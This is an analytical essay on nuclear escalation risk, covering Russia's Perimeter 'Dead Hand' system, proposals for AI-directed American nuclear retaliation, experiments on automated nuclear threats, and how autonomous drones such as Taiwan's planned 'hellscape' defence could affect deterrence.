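| Chance of nuclear use per attack | Chance that all four pass without it |
|---|---|
| 1% | 96% |
| 5% | 81% |
| 10% | 66% |
| 20% | 41% |

Four quiet cases would thus be unsurprising whether the risk per attack were 1% or 5%, although a 5% risk would be intolerable in a long campaign. At the usual 95% confidence level, they rule out only a risk above about 53% per attack. Getting that limit below 1% would take roughly 300 independent cases. Counting every raid on Engels separately would add cases, but most of those raids happened in the same war under the same Russian leaders, so they are far from independent.

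The cases are also not a random sample, because attackers choose targets partly by guessing what the enemy will tolerate, and allies sometimes talk them out of the riskiest ones. The attacks that happen may therefore be safer than those a less careful government or a badly programmed drone would carry out. If Ukraine concluded from Russia's restraint that it could safely strike more sensitive sites, the next attack might be more dangerous, and the record would contain little sign of the change beforehand.

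There are good reasons to think the risk was low, including the surviving forces on each side and the obvious destruction a nuclear war would cause, but these reasons do not depend on the four outcomes. Two weeks after the Armavir strike, Acton similarly warned that an uneventful outcome should not obscure the danger.

Evidence of how the governments responded internally would be more useful than another attack that passed without nuclear escalation. If Russian officers discussed moving missiles after Armavir, or Pakistan prepared warheads after Nur Khan, the attacks were more dangerous than they looked. If nobody in either command considered such steps, the argument that nuclear thresholds are robust would be much stronger. Governments rarely release such records quickly, and the public did not learn of Petrov's 1983 false alarm until years later.

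## Automated nuclear retaliation

After each of the recent attacks on radars, bombers and air bases, people in Moscow, Islamabad or Washington decided how to respond, and none used nuclear weapons. A state can build a system that launches its missiles once sensors indicate a nuclear attack, leaving less of that decision to people. The Soviet Union built something close to this in the 1980s, and two American writers proposed in 2019 that the United States consider doing the same.

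### How Perimeter works

The Soviet system's official name is Perimeter, though many people call it Dead Hand. The journalist David Hoffman, who wrote a book about it, told Daily Kos (2009) that the system dated from the late 1970s, when NATO was preparing to put Pershing II missiles in Europe and Soviet leaders began to fear a decapitation strike.

Blair (1993), in *Russia's Doomsday Weapons*, reconstructed its operation from interviews with Russians who had designed and run it, and American officials confirmed key details. On 13 November 1984, American intelligence tracked two Soviet missiles launched 40 minutes apart, in what looked like an ordinary test. According to Blair, it was an exercise of Perimeter, which works in five steps:

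1. The general staff, the highest military body, sends a message to a special radio station near Moscow. The message contains part of the code that unlocks the missiles, and it allows the station to act without further orders.
2. Devices at the station check whether it has lost contact with the general staff and whether nuclear weapons have exploded nearby.
3. If both have happened, the equipment composes a launch order and sends it through a buried antenna to special rockets as far as 600 miles away.
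4. These rockets, which carry radio transmitters, launch themselves and fly for about 30 minutes over the country's missile fields.
5. The nuclear missiles on the ground receive the signal and launch without any action by their crews.

In the 1984 exercise, a transmitting rocket sent a signal that launched an SS-18 missile in Kazakhstan. The SS-18 flew to a test area on the Kamchatka peninsula.

Isegoria's *Inside the Apocalyptic Soviet Doomsday Machine* (2009) quotes the journalist Nicholas Thompson, who wrote that Perimeter would lie "semi-dormant" until a high official switched it on in a crisis. It would then monitor seismic, radiation and air-pressure sensors for signs of a nuclear explosion.

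This design may have made a launch on a false alarm less likely. According to The Dish's *The Soviet Doomsday Machine* (2009), Thompson thought the Soviets kept Perimeter secret partly from habit and partly for fear that the United States would disable it, but also because they had built it "to deter themselves". Without Perimeter, a Soviet leader who heard that American missiles would land in ten minutes might have felt he had to launch before he died. With it, he could switch the system on and wait. If the alarm was false, no bomb would explode and Perimeter would launch nothing.

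### The officers in the bunker

Accounts differ on how much people still have to do. Blair describes a small team that carries out mechanical procedures while everything else is automatic. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Delegating Destruction*, call the system semi-autonomous because it passes the authority to launch to a lower-level official in a protected bunker. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, summarising Thompson, mentions a single man with a launch button. Beudot, in *Nuclear Nihilism, Creating the Soviet Dead Hand*, describes three duty officers.

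The number of officers matters less than whether they may refuse to launch. If they must follow a procedure, Perimeter is fully automatic once someone has switched it on. If they may refuse, it is a form of pre-delegation in which a machine determines when launch authority passes to them. Even then, they would be in a worse position than Petrov was in 1983. He could see how many missiles the warning system had counted and could telephone his superiors. An officer in the Perimeter bunker would know mainly that the sensors had detected explosions and that nobody in Moscow was answering.

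The United States relied more on people and less on machinery for the same purpose. Blair reports that from the 1950s until at least the mid-1980s, American commanders had authority to order retaliation under similar conditions, including a loss of contact with national leaders and signs of nuclear explosions on American soil.

It is also uncertain how completely the Soviet Union deployed Perimeter. Blair wrote in 1993 that Russia was modernising the system and keeping it constantly on combat alert. ABC News' *Russia's 'Doomsday Machine' Still Ready for Action?* (2009) said only that it might still exist. General Viktor Yesin, who commanded Russia's missile forces in the 1990s, later said that it was working and had even been improved, according to Russian Defense Policy. The 1984 exercise shows that Soviet engineers could connect a radio station, a rocket and a missile, but not that they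 connected thousands of missiles. Nobody set off a nuclear weapon that day, so the engineers must have simulated or bypassed the part of the system that detects explosions.

A RAND study treats a false indication by Perimeter, also known as Dead Hand, as one of three main routes to an inadvertent nuclear war. The study uses fault trees, which are diagrams of the failures that would have to combine to cause a disaster. For Perimeter to cause such a war, someone has to switch the system on, the sensors have to register an explosion that did not happen, contact with the leadership has to fail, and the officers have to agree to launch.

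Suppose that leaders have switched it on in a crisis. There is a 1% chance that the sensors report a false explosion, a 1% chance that contact with Moscow fails for some harmless reason, and a 50% chance that the officers launch if both happen. If these failures are independent, the chance of a mistaken launch is

0.01 × 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.005%

or 1 in 20,000. Now suppose that the crisis has become a conventional war, and that drones and missiles are hitting command posts around Moscow. The chance of losing contact might be 50%, and large conventional explosions might confuse the sensors 10% of the time. The chance of a mistaken launch is then 2.5%, or 1 in 40. These figures are invented, but they show how conventional weapons, including autonomous ones, could make a nuclear system much more dangerous without touching a single nuclear missile.

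### The case for an American version

Lowther and McGiffin (2019), in *America Needs a “Dead Hand”*, argue that the United States may need an automated response of its own. Russia and China, they write, are developing weapons such as stealthy cruise missiles, which radar may miss, and hypersonic cruise missiles, which might arrive six minutes after launch. An American president might be unable to detect such an attack, choose a response and transmit the order in time. If Russia or China believed this, the threat of retaliation would no longer deter them. An automated response would, in their view, restore deterrence because it would not depend on the president surviving or deciding quickly.

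Under Lowther and McGiffin's proposal, the president would choose in advance how to respond to each kind of attack. Artificial intelligence would then detect an attack, select the matching response and direct the launch. They acknowledge that this goes well beyond Perimeter, since the system would act on its own assessment of an incoming attack. Perimeter waits for an explosion, so a false missile warning alone can't trigger it. The American system would lack this protection because it would automate launch on warning.

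Lowther and McGiffin also discuss three alternatives. The United States could make its forces more likely to survive a first strike, for example by moving land-based missiles by road and rail. It could improve its intelligence about enemy preparations and adopt a policy of attacking first. Or it could place missiles near its rivals' borders, so that those rivals faced the same time pressure and had a reason to negotiate. Each has drawbacks, and the second would make every rival fear that an American intelligence report could trigger an attack. But the first addresses their main worry without giving a computer the power to start a nuclear war. Lowther and McGiffin do not insist on automation, and write that their main concern is to make people take shrinking decision time seriously.

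O'Brien (2019), in *Whither Skynet?*, replies that the time to decide has not shrunk much. Russia's Avangard glide vehicle follows an unpredictable path, but over a long distance it is slower than an ordinary ballistic missile, so a president would have longer to decide. Cruise missiles fired from submarines could already threaten Washington during the Cold War. O'Brien thinks Russia designed its new weapons mainly to get past American missile defences, which is also how Putin has described them.

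One of these weapons is Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo with intercontinental range and a very powerful nuclear warhead. *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, August 2026) still lists nuclear-armed underwater drones among the systems Russia is developing. Poseidon has no crew, but if a person chooses its target before launch, it is not an autonomous weapon by the Pentagon's definition. O'Brien points out that it could destroy a port but could not reach Strategic Command's headquarters at Offutt Air Force Base in Nebraska, and would be unlikely to get close enough to Washington to threaten the leadership. It could attack submarine bases, but some American missile submarines are always at sea.

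Poseidon therefore does little to support the case for faster retaliation. Its danger is that a government that launched it on the first day of a war and agreed to a ceasefire on the third might be unable to call it back. A 10,000 km voyage at 100 km/h would take more than four days, and radio hardly penetrates seawater.

O'Brien also doubts that a computer would have good enough information. An enemy would want to feed false data to American sensors before a war and destroy those sensors once it begins. Lowther and McGiffin mention a program that plays the board game Go better than any human, but both players in Go can see every piece. They concede that no program can learn how to fight nuclear wars by repeatedly fighting real ones.

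The remaining problem is decapitation, an attack that kills the president and might prevent retaliation even if the submarines survive. O'Brien suggests mobile command posts, a presidential aircraft that can refuel in the air, or sealed letters with instructions for submarine captains in case their government is destroyed. The letters remove the need for a quick decision and leave a person to judge, perhaps days later, whether the government has been destroyed.

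### The price of a mistake

During the Cold War, false alarms did not lead to a launch, because people doubted them. An automated system would need some other check on false alarms, and it would also depend on data that people had selected. *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025) describes VRYAN, a Soviet computer program that assessed the risk of an American first strike. Soviet officials gave it mainly information that fitted their belief in American aggression. Its results contributed to a scare in 1983, when Soviet nuclear forces went to higher readiness during a NATO exercise. VRYAN could not launch anything, but a similar error in an automated launch system might have been impossible to correct.

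An attacker could also try to hack the system, either to trigger a launch, perhaps to start a war between two of its enemies, or to disable the system before a first strike. If the system were disabled, its owner might be worse off than if it had never automated, because it would have relied on a guarantee that no longer existed. Schwartz and Horowitz cite wargames by Jacquelyn Schneider and colleagues in which many players who could exploit a weakness in the enemy's nuclear command system did so. In one scenario, between 11% and 21% of these groups launched a nuclear attack.

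Small yearly risks add up if a state keeps such a system for decades. Suppose that the chance of a mistaken launch is 0.1% a year. Over 30 years, the chance of at least one is

1 − 0.999^30 ≈ 3%

The table gives the same calculation for other yearly risks, and for two rivals that each have such a system.

| Chance of a mistaken launch per year | One state, over 30 years | Two states, over 30 years |
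|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.3% | 0.6% |
| 0.1% | 3% | 6% |
| 1% | 26% | 45% |

A defender of automation could reply that a deliberate attack might be more likely than a mistaken launch. If the two would do equal harm, automation makes sense only if it lowers the yearly chance of an enemy first strike by more than it raises the chance of a mistaken launch. If the chance of a first strike is 0.2% without automation, a system with a 0.1% risk of a mistaken launch has to prevent half of all first strikes to break even. If the chance is 0.05%, the system would add more risk than it removed even if it deterred every attack. A country with submarines that an enemy can't find probably already faces a low chance of a first strike, so automation could reduce it only slightly.

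Testing could not confirm that the annual risk of failure is as low as 0.1%, because showing this with 95% confidence would take about 3,000 years of faultless operation. Switching the system on only in a crisis, as the Soviets planned, greatly reduces the time in which it can fail, but concentrates the risk in the days when false alarms are most believable.

These risks explain why few people who work on nuclear policy want to automate the launch decision. In *AI Can Play a Limited but Crucial Role With Nuclear Weapons*, a commentary for the conservative Heritage Foundation, Peters (2026) favours using AI to study how conflicts escalate but thinks the risks of reducing human involvement in launches probably outweigh the benefits.

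### Threats that leave something to chance

A government might still automate nuclear retaliation to make its threats believable, which is a separate aim from surviving an attack. Suppose a nuclear-armed state seizes a neighbour's territory and threatens to use nuclear weapons if anyone intervenes. Carrying out the threat against another nuclear power would be close to suicide, so that power may not believe it.

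Thomas Schelling offered two ways around this. The first is commitment, which means giving up the ability to back down. In the game of chicken, two drivers race towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who visibly throws his steering wheel out of the window leaves it to the other to avoid the crash. The second is what he called "the threat that leaves something to chance". Schwartz and Horowitz recall his example of two mountain climbers tied together. If one threatens to jump, the other won't believe him, but if he moves closer to the edge, where he might slip, the other may give in to end the danger.

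An automated launch system could make a nuclear threat more credible in two ways. It removes the human hesitation, caused by fear of retaliation, that makes the threat hard to believe. It may also malfunction, which creates a risk of a launch that no one ordered.

A simple condition shows when such a threat should work. Let *p* be the chance of nuclear use if the target defies the threat, and *a* the chance if it complies. Let *N* be the target's loss from nuclear use, and *C* its loss from giving in. The target does better to give in if

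(*p* − *a*) × *N* > *C*

If the target would lose 1,000 units from nuclear use and 20 from giving in, a threat gives it reason to give in only when defiance raises the probability of nuclear use by more than 2 percentage points. A threat can therefore work even if it will probably not be carried out. But a risk of accident that remains after the target gives in provides no leverage, because the target faces it either way.

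A commitment also has to be visible to the other side. Perimeter could not deter anyone who did not know about it, which fits Thompson's view that its builders had other purposes. The commitment has to come first as well, because if both drivers throw away their steering wheels, neither can prevent the crash.

### The British experiments

Schwartz and Horowitz tested whether automation makes a nuclear threat more persuasive. Their 2025 preprint and 2026 journal article report the same three experiments, so the article is not a replication of the preprint. Participants read about a crisis in 2030 in which Russia has invaded Estonia, a NATO member. In the scenario, Putin announces that Russia will launch at least one nuclear weapon at targets in Britain and elsewhere in Europe if NATO uses missiles or strike aircraft against his forces.

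In one version, people remain in control of the launch. In the other, Putin announces that Russia's AI systems will launch automatically if Russian sensors detect a NATO missile launch or strike aircraft. In both, British and American intelligence agencies confirm that he has given the order, and in the automated version they also confirm that the system is on.

In the first experiment, in September 2023, 800 members of the British public read a threat that stated explicitly whether Putin or a computer would make the final decision. The second, with about 1,060 people in February 2024, left out that sentence, since a real system might include a way to override it. Each person in these two experiments read either the automated or the non-automated threat. In October 2024, 117 members of Parliament read both threats in random order, with the milder wording from the second experiment.

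| Effect of automating the threat | Public, 2023 | Public, 2024 | MPs, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected chance of nuclear use if NATO intervenes | Up 12.3 points | Up | No clear change |
| Support for intervening | Down | No clear change | Down about 9 points |
| Expected chance of accidental use if NATO does not intervene | Up more than 13 points | Up | No clear change |

In the first study, 20% of people strongly opposed intervention after the automated threat, compared with 10.9% after the other threat. The War on the Rocks article reports an effect of more than 13 points on the threat's credibility among the public. It mentions a sample of over 1,000, so the credibility figure may come from the second study.

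The MPs' answers are harder to explain. They gave nearly the same chance of nuclear use for the ordinary threat (38.5%) and the automated one (39.1%), yet fewer of them wanted to intervene when the threat was automated. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the MPs may have felt less sure of their estimate for the automated threat because nobody can bargain with a computer. MPs may also have thought that an unprecedented machine would give them a better excuse to voters for backing down. The experiment did not test either explanation.

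The nine-point shift is about ten MPs, and automation moved average support by only 0.18 on the full seven-point scale. The preprint also includes a vaguer warning from Putin that did not mention nuclear weapons. Compared with that warning, an explicit nuclear threat moved average support by 0.39, about twice as much as automation did.

The public's answers also raise a problem for the theory. In the first study, automation raised the expected risk from intervening by about 12 points and the expected risk of an accident without intervention by about 13. The difference between the two risks, *p* − *a*, hardly changed, so automation should have given people no more reason to back down. Perhaps they did not compare the risks in this way, or assumed that Russia would switch the system off once NATO gave in. They may also have wanted less involvement in a more frightening crisis.

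The experiments involved one country, one aggressor and one kind of crisis. Participants could not consult advisers, negotiate with Russia or issue a counterthreat. They were also assured that the system existed, which removed the most important practical doubt. In a real crisis, the target would first have to decide whether to believe that it did.

### Claiming a machine that does not exist

A government can try to gain leverage by falsely claiming that it has automated nuclear retaliation. The target responds to what it believes, so a convincing bluff would work as well as a real system, without the risk of a mistaken automated launch. Outsiders would struggle to disprove the claim. Schwartz and Horowitz note in War on the Rocks that no state would publish the source code of its launch system, because an enemy might find a weakness in it.

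The target doesn't have to be convinced. Suppose it thinks that a human leader would carry out the threat 5% of the time and an automated system 90% of the time. If it gives the claim of automation only a 20% chance of being true, its estimate of the risk becomes

0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 5% = 22%

which is more than four times as high as before.

The bluff is harder to believe because rivals know that leaders dislike giving up control of important decisions. A rival may therefore put the chance much lower than 20%. Schwartz and Horowitz think the claim would be more believable from a government that is losing a war or does not trust its own army. A public announcement might help, since the leader would lose credibility if someone exposed the lie. A demonstration may look like any other missile test, as the launches of 1984 did, so it would help less than it seems.

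A bluff can also do harm if the rival believes it. The rival may respond by building a real system, or it may plan to destroy the supposed system at the start of a war, which would mean attacking nuclear command posts it would otherwise have left alone.

### Which states would automate

Horowitz conjectures that states unsure of their second-strike capability are more likely to use AI dangerously. The origin of Perimeter supports this, since Soviet leaders built the system when they feared a decapitating strike. The Soviet Union had thousands of warheads at the time, but its leaders doubted whether anyone would be alive to order their use. The conjecture therefore has to cover confidence in the command system as well as in the weapons, and counting missiles would not be enough to test it.

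These two kinds of doubt give states reasons to choose different systems. A state that expects its missiles to survive an attack, but doubts that its leaders will, can use a system like Perimeter, which waits for an explosion. Such a system is of little use to a state that expects to lose its missiles. Yesin said of Russia that by the time Perimeter worked, few missiles would be left to launch. A state with a small, exposed arsenal would instead be tempted to automate launch on warning, where a false alarm is enough to start a war. If Horowitz is right, the most vulnerable states would be drawn to the more dangerous design, though they may also have the poorest sensors to run it.

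The British experiments suggest that Russia could automate nuclear retaliation to coerce its neighbours even if it were sure of its second strike. Unlike the United States, Britain, France and China, it has made no pledge of human control. Schwartz and Horowitz list defeat on the conventional battlefield as a separate motive. They advise states to strengthen their second-strike forces, but this would reduce only the motive that comes from fear of losing those forces. It could also backfire if a rival saw the new weapons as a threat to its own forces. *Nukes and AI*, a discussion published by ChinaTalk, claims that Russia needs an automated nuclear chain of command while the United States does not.

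Horowitz's conjecture is hard to test because only nine states have nuclear weapons and they keep their launch procedures secret. Researchers would have to measure a government's confidence in the security of its nuclear forces before it automated their launch, since having an automated system may make it feel safer. Archives could provide this evidence for the Cold War. Today, China may be the most useful case. Schwartz and Horowitz expect its arsenal to grow from roughly 600 warheads to about 1,500 by 2035. If the conjecture is right, China should become less interested in automated launch as its forces become more secure. Growing interest would be evidence against the conjecture, unless China's leaders believed that American sensors and missile defences were improving even faster.

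An experiment could separate the motives more clearly. Researchers could put officers in command of a fictional nuclear state and randomly vary how many of its missiles would survive an attack, whether its leaders would survive, and whether it was losing a conventional war. They could offer the officers several launch systems, including one that launches only after an explosion and one that launches on warning. Officers are not heads of government, and their choices in a game would have no real consequences, but the results would show which of these fears makes people most willing to give up control.

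## How autonomous weapons could strengthen deterrence

Automated retaliation deters by threatening to punish an attacker. A defender can also deter by making an attack likely to fail, which strategists call deterrence by denial. Cheap autonomous weapons may be well suited to denial, and they could also make relations between nuclear-armed states more stable in other ways.

### Making an invasion fail

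Suppose a government values a conquest at 100 units and expects to lose 30 units in the attempt whether or not it succeeds. It expects to gain by attacking only if it thinks its chance of success is above 30%. A defender that lowers that estimate from 60% to 20% deters the attack without threatening the attacker's cities. The defender's threat to resist is also easy to believe, since a country under invasion would certainly fire on the invading fleet.

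The most developed plan of this kind concerns Taiwan, which China claims as its territory. In June 2024 Admiral Samuel Paparo, commander of American forces in the Indo-Pacific, said he would turn the Taiwan Strait into an "unmanned hellscape" if China invaded. CNAS's *Hellscape for Taiwan* (2026), by Stacie Pettyjohn and Molly Campbell, adapts the idea into a defence that Taiwan could run by itself.

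The strait is about 170 km wide. In the plan, long-range air, surface and underwater drones start attacking about 80 km from Taiwan's coast, damaging ships and making them use up their defensive missiles. Between 40 km and 5 km from the beach, sea mines slow the landing craft, making them easier targets for more drones. Short-range drones cover the last 5 km and the beaches. China would jam radio and satellite navigation, so many of these weapons would have to work without an operator.

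CNAS cites an estimate that China's amphibious ships can land 19,000 troops in one trip. The Allies landed about 156,000 on the first day in Normandy. China would have to use the same ships repeatedly, and its losses would accumulate. If a share *s* of the ships survives each crossing and the survivors return safely for more troops, the total number that ever lands is

19,000 × (*s* + *s*² + *s*³ + …) = 19,000 × *s*/(1 − *s*)

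| Ships lost per crossing | Troops that ever land |
|---|---|
| 10% | 171,000 |
| 20% | 76,000 |
| 30% | 44,000 |
| 50% | 19,000 |

The loss rates are hypothetical, but raising them from 10% to 30% per crossing cuts the landing force by about three quarters, so the defender doesn't have to sink the whole fleet at once. The real troop totals would be higher because China plans to requisition civilian ships and land some troops by air.

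A defence like this hardly threatens China's nuclear forces. A drone with a range of only 80 km can't reach the mainland from Taiwan, and a rival can judge a drone's range from outside more easily than its software. The American version would be less reassuring because, as CNAS points out, US forces would need longer-range drones unless they were stationed on Taiwan, and those drones could reach more targets in China.

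Taiwan might also be tempted to strike more distant targets. In *The Arsenal of Autonomy*, Hanacek and Richards open their case for Taiwanese drones with Ukraine's attack on Russian bombers in Operation Spiderweb. If Taiwan launched a similar attack on bases that hold China's DF-26 missiles, which can carry nuclear or conventional warheads, its defence would also threaten China's nuclear forces.

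The same weapons can help an attacker. In the Wall Street Journal's *See the Drone ‘Hellscape’ That Taiwan Hopes Will Stop China* (2026), Ian Easton of the US Naval War College says China plans to use large numbers of drones against Taiwan. These drones could hunt for air defences and missile launchers before an invasion fleet sailed. Geography still favours Taiwan, because an invading army has to cross the strait in large, visible ships, while Taiwan can hide its drones in trucks and warehouses.

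The deterrent value of Taiwan's drones depends on their surviving China's opening bombardment. Easton warns that if a Chinese surprise attack succeeded, the invasion fleet would face small drone raids instead of mass swarms. Keeping the drones in a few depots would give China a reason to strike first and Taiwan a reason to launch early. CNAS therefore wants Taiwan to rely on camouflage, movement and strengthened shelters, and to save its drones until the fleet crosses the strait.

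Targeting under the plan would also be crude. Taiwan would attack any ship approaching the island, because jamming would make it hard to pick out the most valuable ones. This is sensible once an invasion has begun, but it would be disastrous if someone activated the drones during a Chinese exercise or while merchant ships were still in the strait.

China could respond by blockading Taiwan instead of invading it. *Towards a Layered Denial Strategy* (2026) argues that drone boats could make a blockade harder to enforce, as Ukraine's did in the Black Sea, although the waters around Taiwan differ from the Black Sea in important ways.

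Taiwan is still far from having these forces. According to United Daily News's summary of the Journal's report, Taiwan's parliament passed a law in August 2026 that provides NT$240 billion (roughly $7 billion) over six years, and the defence ministry plans to buy more than 200,000 drones and 1,300 uncrewed boats. Pettyjohn told the Journal that six years should be long enough to build the industry and make the plan workable, but training and reorganisation would be difficult. A slow build-up can be dangerous, because a government that expects an invasion to become impossible may prefer to attack sooner.

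In the Modern War Institute's *Hellscape Defense in Taiwan*, Wes Hutto doubts that Taiwan will complete the change. He argues that its armed forces value fighter jets and warships partly as symbols of statehood, and that its main parties disagree about whether China is a threat. He concludes that Taiwan still needs a firm American commitment. If he is right, drones would not remove the possibility of a war between the United States and China, both nuclear powers.

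Deterrence by denial is safest when the attacker is convinced before invading that the invasion would fail. If China invaded Taiwan and began losing its ships, its leaders might consider nuclear threats to avoid a humiliating defeat. Horowitz and colleagues warned in 2019 that if automation gives one side a large conventional advantage, the weaker side may rely more on nuclear weapons. Taiwan therefore has a reason to demonstrate its drones publicly, even though this would help China prepare against them.

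### Losing a machine instead of a crew

In October 2015 Turkey shot down a Russian drone that had strayed into its airspace, and Russia publicly ignored the loss. A month later Turkey shot down a crewed Russian jet, and Russia bombed Turkish-backed rebels and supply convoys in Syria. The political scientist Erik Lin-Greenberg uses these events in *Wargame of Drones* (2022) to introduce "remote-controlled restraint", the idea that governments retaliate less when they lose a machine than when they lose people. The two cases can't prove the idea, since Russia may have been less patient the second time.

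He tested the idea with 28 people with military experience, whom he randomly assigned to seven teams. Each team had 30 minutes to write a response plan for a senior commander. In the scenario, an American ally called Dakastan has a territorial dispute with its neighbour, Katunia, and a Katunian missile brings down an unarmed American reconnaissance plane in Dakastani airspace. Four teams learned that the plane was a Predator drone. The other three learned that it was a crewed MC-12 and that all four people aboard had died. The rest of the scenario was identical.

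| Number of teams that | Drone lost (4 teams) | Crew lost (3 teams) |
|---|---|---|
| recommended military strikes | 0 | 3 |
| planned a military recovery operation | 1, if it was easy | 2 |
| worried that retaliation would escalate the crisis | 4 | 2 |
| worried about looking weak | 3 | 2 |

If the type of aircraft made no difference and three of the seven teams would have recommended strikes anyway, there was a 1 in 35 chance (about 3%) that they would be exactly the three that lost a crew. Lin-Greenberg does not rely on statistics from so few games. He also surveyed 158 American officers, who chose a response from a list running from no action to a limited airstrike. On average they chose milder responses to the loss of a drone than to the loss of a crewed aircraft, even when the pilot had survived, so deaths do not explain all of the difference.

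The discussions help explain the result. People who had lost a drone joked about it, and one officer said, "We are not going to war over a Predator". But most drone teams did not want to ignore the attack. One planned to send fighter jets to escort later drones and threatened to retaliate if Katunia attacked again. The escorts would put pilots back into the same airspace, where another missile might kill them.

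Later accounts seem to add little independent evidence. The Pardee School's *The Remote Revolution*, which covers a talk on Lin-Greenberg's book, describes the same split between teams, apparently from the same games. In 2023 the United States lost a drone to a Russian fighter over the Black Sea, and the incident did not lead to war, which is consistent with his theory.

The games used remotely piloted aircraft, so they are weaker evidence about autonomous weapons. A government would probably show the same restraint after losing an autonomous drone, but not after being attacked by one. If a drone sinks a crewed ship, the ship's government has lost people, and it hardly matters that nobody was aboard the drone. Most ships in an invasion fleet would carry crews, so this restraint would do little to limit a war over Taiwan. It would probably be strongest when uncrewed patrols destroy only each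 other.

Players in the games also knew for certain that Katunia had attacked a peaceful aircraft. An autonomous drone might have fired first, and its owner might not know why. Lin-Greenberg could test how this uncertainty affects players by telling some teams that their own drone's software may have started the fight. He expects states to show less restraint if repeated losses make it hard to carry out their operations. That would happen sooner to a state with few drones.

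### Probing and the stability–instability paradox

If governments rarely retaliate for lost drones, their rivals have less reason to avoid shooting drones down. Lin-Greenberg reports this effect in a further wargame. Governments may also send drones where they would not risk a pilot. Lin-Greenberg's *Game of Drones*, which presents an earlier version of the theory, argues that drones make disputes more frequent but less intense.

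Replacing crewed aircraft with drones reduces the total risk of war only if it makes each incident safer by a larger factor than it makes incidents more common. Suppose two states have two incidents a year between crewed aircraft, each with a 1% chance of leading to war, so the yearly risk is about 2%. If drones cut the chance to 0.3% per incident but increase the number of incidents to ten, the yearly risk rises to about 3%.

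Replacing crews may also weaken deterrence. A crewed ship in disputed waters deters partly because an attack on it would kill people and pressure its government to respond. This may be why crewed systems seemed to deter better in RAND's wargame. A state could keep some crews in the area, but it would also keep some of the risk that drones were meant to remove.

The stability–instability paradox is a similar problem with nuclear weapons. If two states can each retaliate after a nuclear first strike, neither expects the other to start a nuclear war over a small dispute, so each may feel free to start one.

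Let *G* be what a government gains from a limited attack, *e* the chance that the attack leads to nuclear war, and *N* the government's loss in such a war. If other costs are small, the attack looks worthwhile when

*G* > *e* × *N*

Suppose a border raid is worth 5 units to a government and nuclear war would be a loss of 1,000. If *e*, the chance that a raid leads to nuclear war, is 1%, the expected loss is 10 and the government does not attack. If *e* falls to 0.2%, the expected loss is 2, so it attacks. Ten raids a year would then carry a combined nuclear risk of about 2%, compared with no risk from raids when the higher *e* deterred them.

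This result is not inevitable. The government may have nothing to gain from a raid, or it may expect the raid to fail. Denial can counter the paradox by creating that expectation. The paradox also requires leaders to believe that they can keep a small war from escalating, a belief that may have encouraged India and Pakistan in May 2025. Leaders who lose that belief may become more cautious, but if they lose it during a war, they may also start preparing their nuclear weapons.

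Autonomous weapons could strengthen the paradox by persuading leaders that limited attacks would risk little and stay under control. Taiwan has completed flight simulations for autonomous swarms intended to counter China's military pressure short of war, according to Tom's Hardware's *Taiwan working on autonomous drone swarms*. Taiwan often sends F-16s when Chinese military aircraft enter its air defence identification zone, a wide area in which it monitors approaching planes. Sending drones instead would put fewer pilots at risk. But China might respond with more frequent drone flights, and officers on both sides might get used to losing drones. An officer might then misjudge an attack on a crewed aircraft.

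### Protecting a small arsenal

Autonomy could also make nuclear forces harder to destroy. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* suggests that states with few nuclear weapons might gain from uncrewed bombers or submarines that stay out for months, because crewed ones have to return to base more often.

Suppose a state has four missile submarines but can keep only one at sea, and an attacker can destroy any that are in port. If the attacker has a 30% chance of finding and sinking a submarine at sea, it has a 30% chance of destroying the whole force. If uncrewed submarines let the state keep three at sea, the chance of losing them all falls to

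0.3³ = 2.7%

This assumes the attacker's chances against each one are independent. If all three make the same unusual noise or follow the same search-avoidance program, an attacker who learns to find one may find the others, and the chance moves back towards 30%.

A submarine without a crew has nobody aboard to repair an engine, notice tampering or question an order. Someone might hack it, or it might stop responding to its owner. Horowitz therefore expects most states to reject uncrewed nuclear platforms if they think they would lose control of them. General Robin Rand, who then led the US Air Force's nuclear command, said in 2016 that he wanted a crew aboard the new B-21 bomber, especially for nuclear missions. Russia is the main exception because of its nuclear torpedo, Poseidon, and Horowitz notes that Russian sources have also discussed uncrewed nuclear bombers.

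An autonomous weapon's location would affect how other states see it. An uncrewed submarine hidden near its own country's coast could provide a second strike. If it were off an enemy's coast, it could strike with very little warning, so the enemy might treat it as a first-strike weapon and try to destroy it in a crisis.

Uncrewed vehicles can help protect a state's nuclear forces even if its warheads stay on crewed submarines and trucks. They could patrol the waters around a submarine base or act as decoys. Horowitz and colleagues also think automation could help leaders' orders reach nuclear forces when communications are damaged. A drone that relays an order doesn't decide whether to launch a nuclear weapon, but it must be able to reject a false order.

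Better warning could also reduce pressure, mainly by revealing an enemy's preparations, because detecting a launch faster gains only minutes. Lin-Greenberg describes a proposal by Mahnken, Sharp and Kim called "deterrence by detection", in which drones watch for military movements so that the defender can prepare and the attacker loses the benefit of surprise. A nervous government might also use such drones to confirm that its rival's army is still in barracks, and so leave its own missiles at their bases.

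That reassurance would disappear if the drones failed or the rival shot them down during a crisis. The rival also can't rule out that drones watching its barracks are looking for its missile trucks. Surveillance is more likely to calm both sides if it covers roads and army bases near the border but avoids areas where nuclear launchers are hidden.

A state whose nuclear forces are protected well enough that it no longer fears a disarming strike has less reason to adopt launch on warning, which makes a hasty nuclear launch less likely. But it may also become bolder in conventional disputes, as the stability–instability paradox suggests, and this would create more crises in which leaders have to make nuclear decisions.

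### Military caution and what governments buy

Horowitz argues that armed forces want weapons that work and leaders want to control how a war escalates, so both would avoid handing dangerous decisions to unreliable machines. He reports that doubts about whether anyone can fully test AI in critical systems are a major obstacle to the American military adopting it. The Pentagon's 2022 nuclear policy also promised to keep a person involved in all actions critical to the president's decisions to start or stop using nuclear weapons.

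The public record supports this argument best in the case of nuclear launch. Four nuclear powers have pledged to keep humans in control of it, and the United States did not choose an uncrewed B-21 for nuclear missions. But pledges are weaker evidence than tests or purchases, and governments keep most information about nuclear command systems secret.

Conventional forces are adopting autonomy faster. The 2026 order to update the autonomous weapons policy and the new Autonomous Warfare Command show that political leaders can push a cautious Pentagon to move more quickly. The existing policy already lets those leaders waive its review in urgent cases. Neither the order nor the command shows that the Pentagon has stopped testing its weapons properly.

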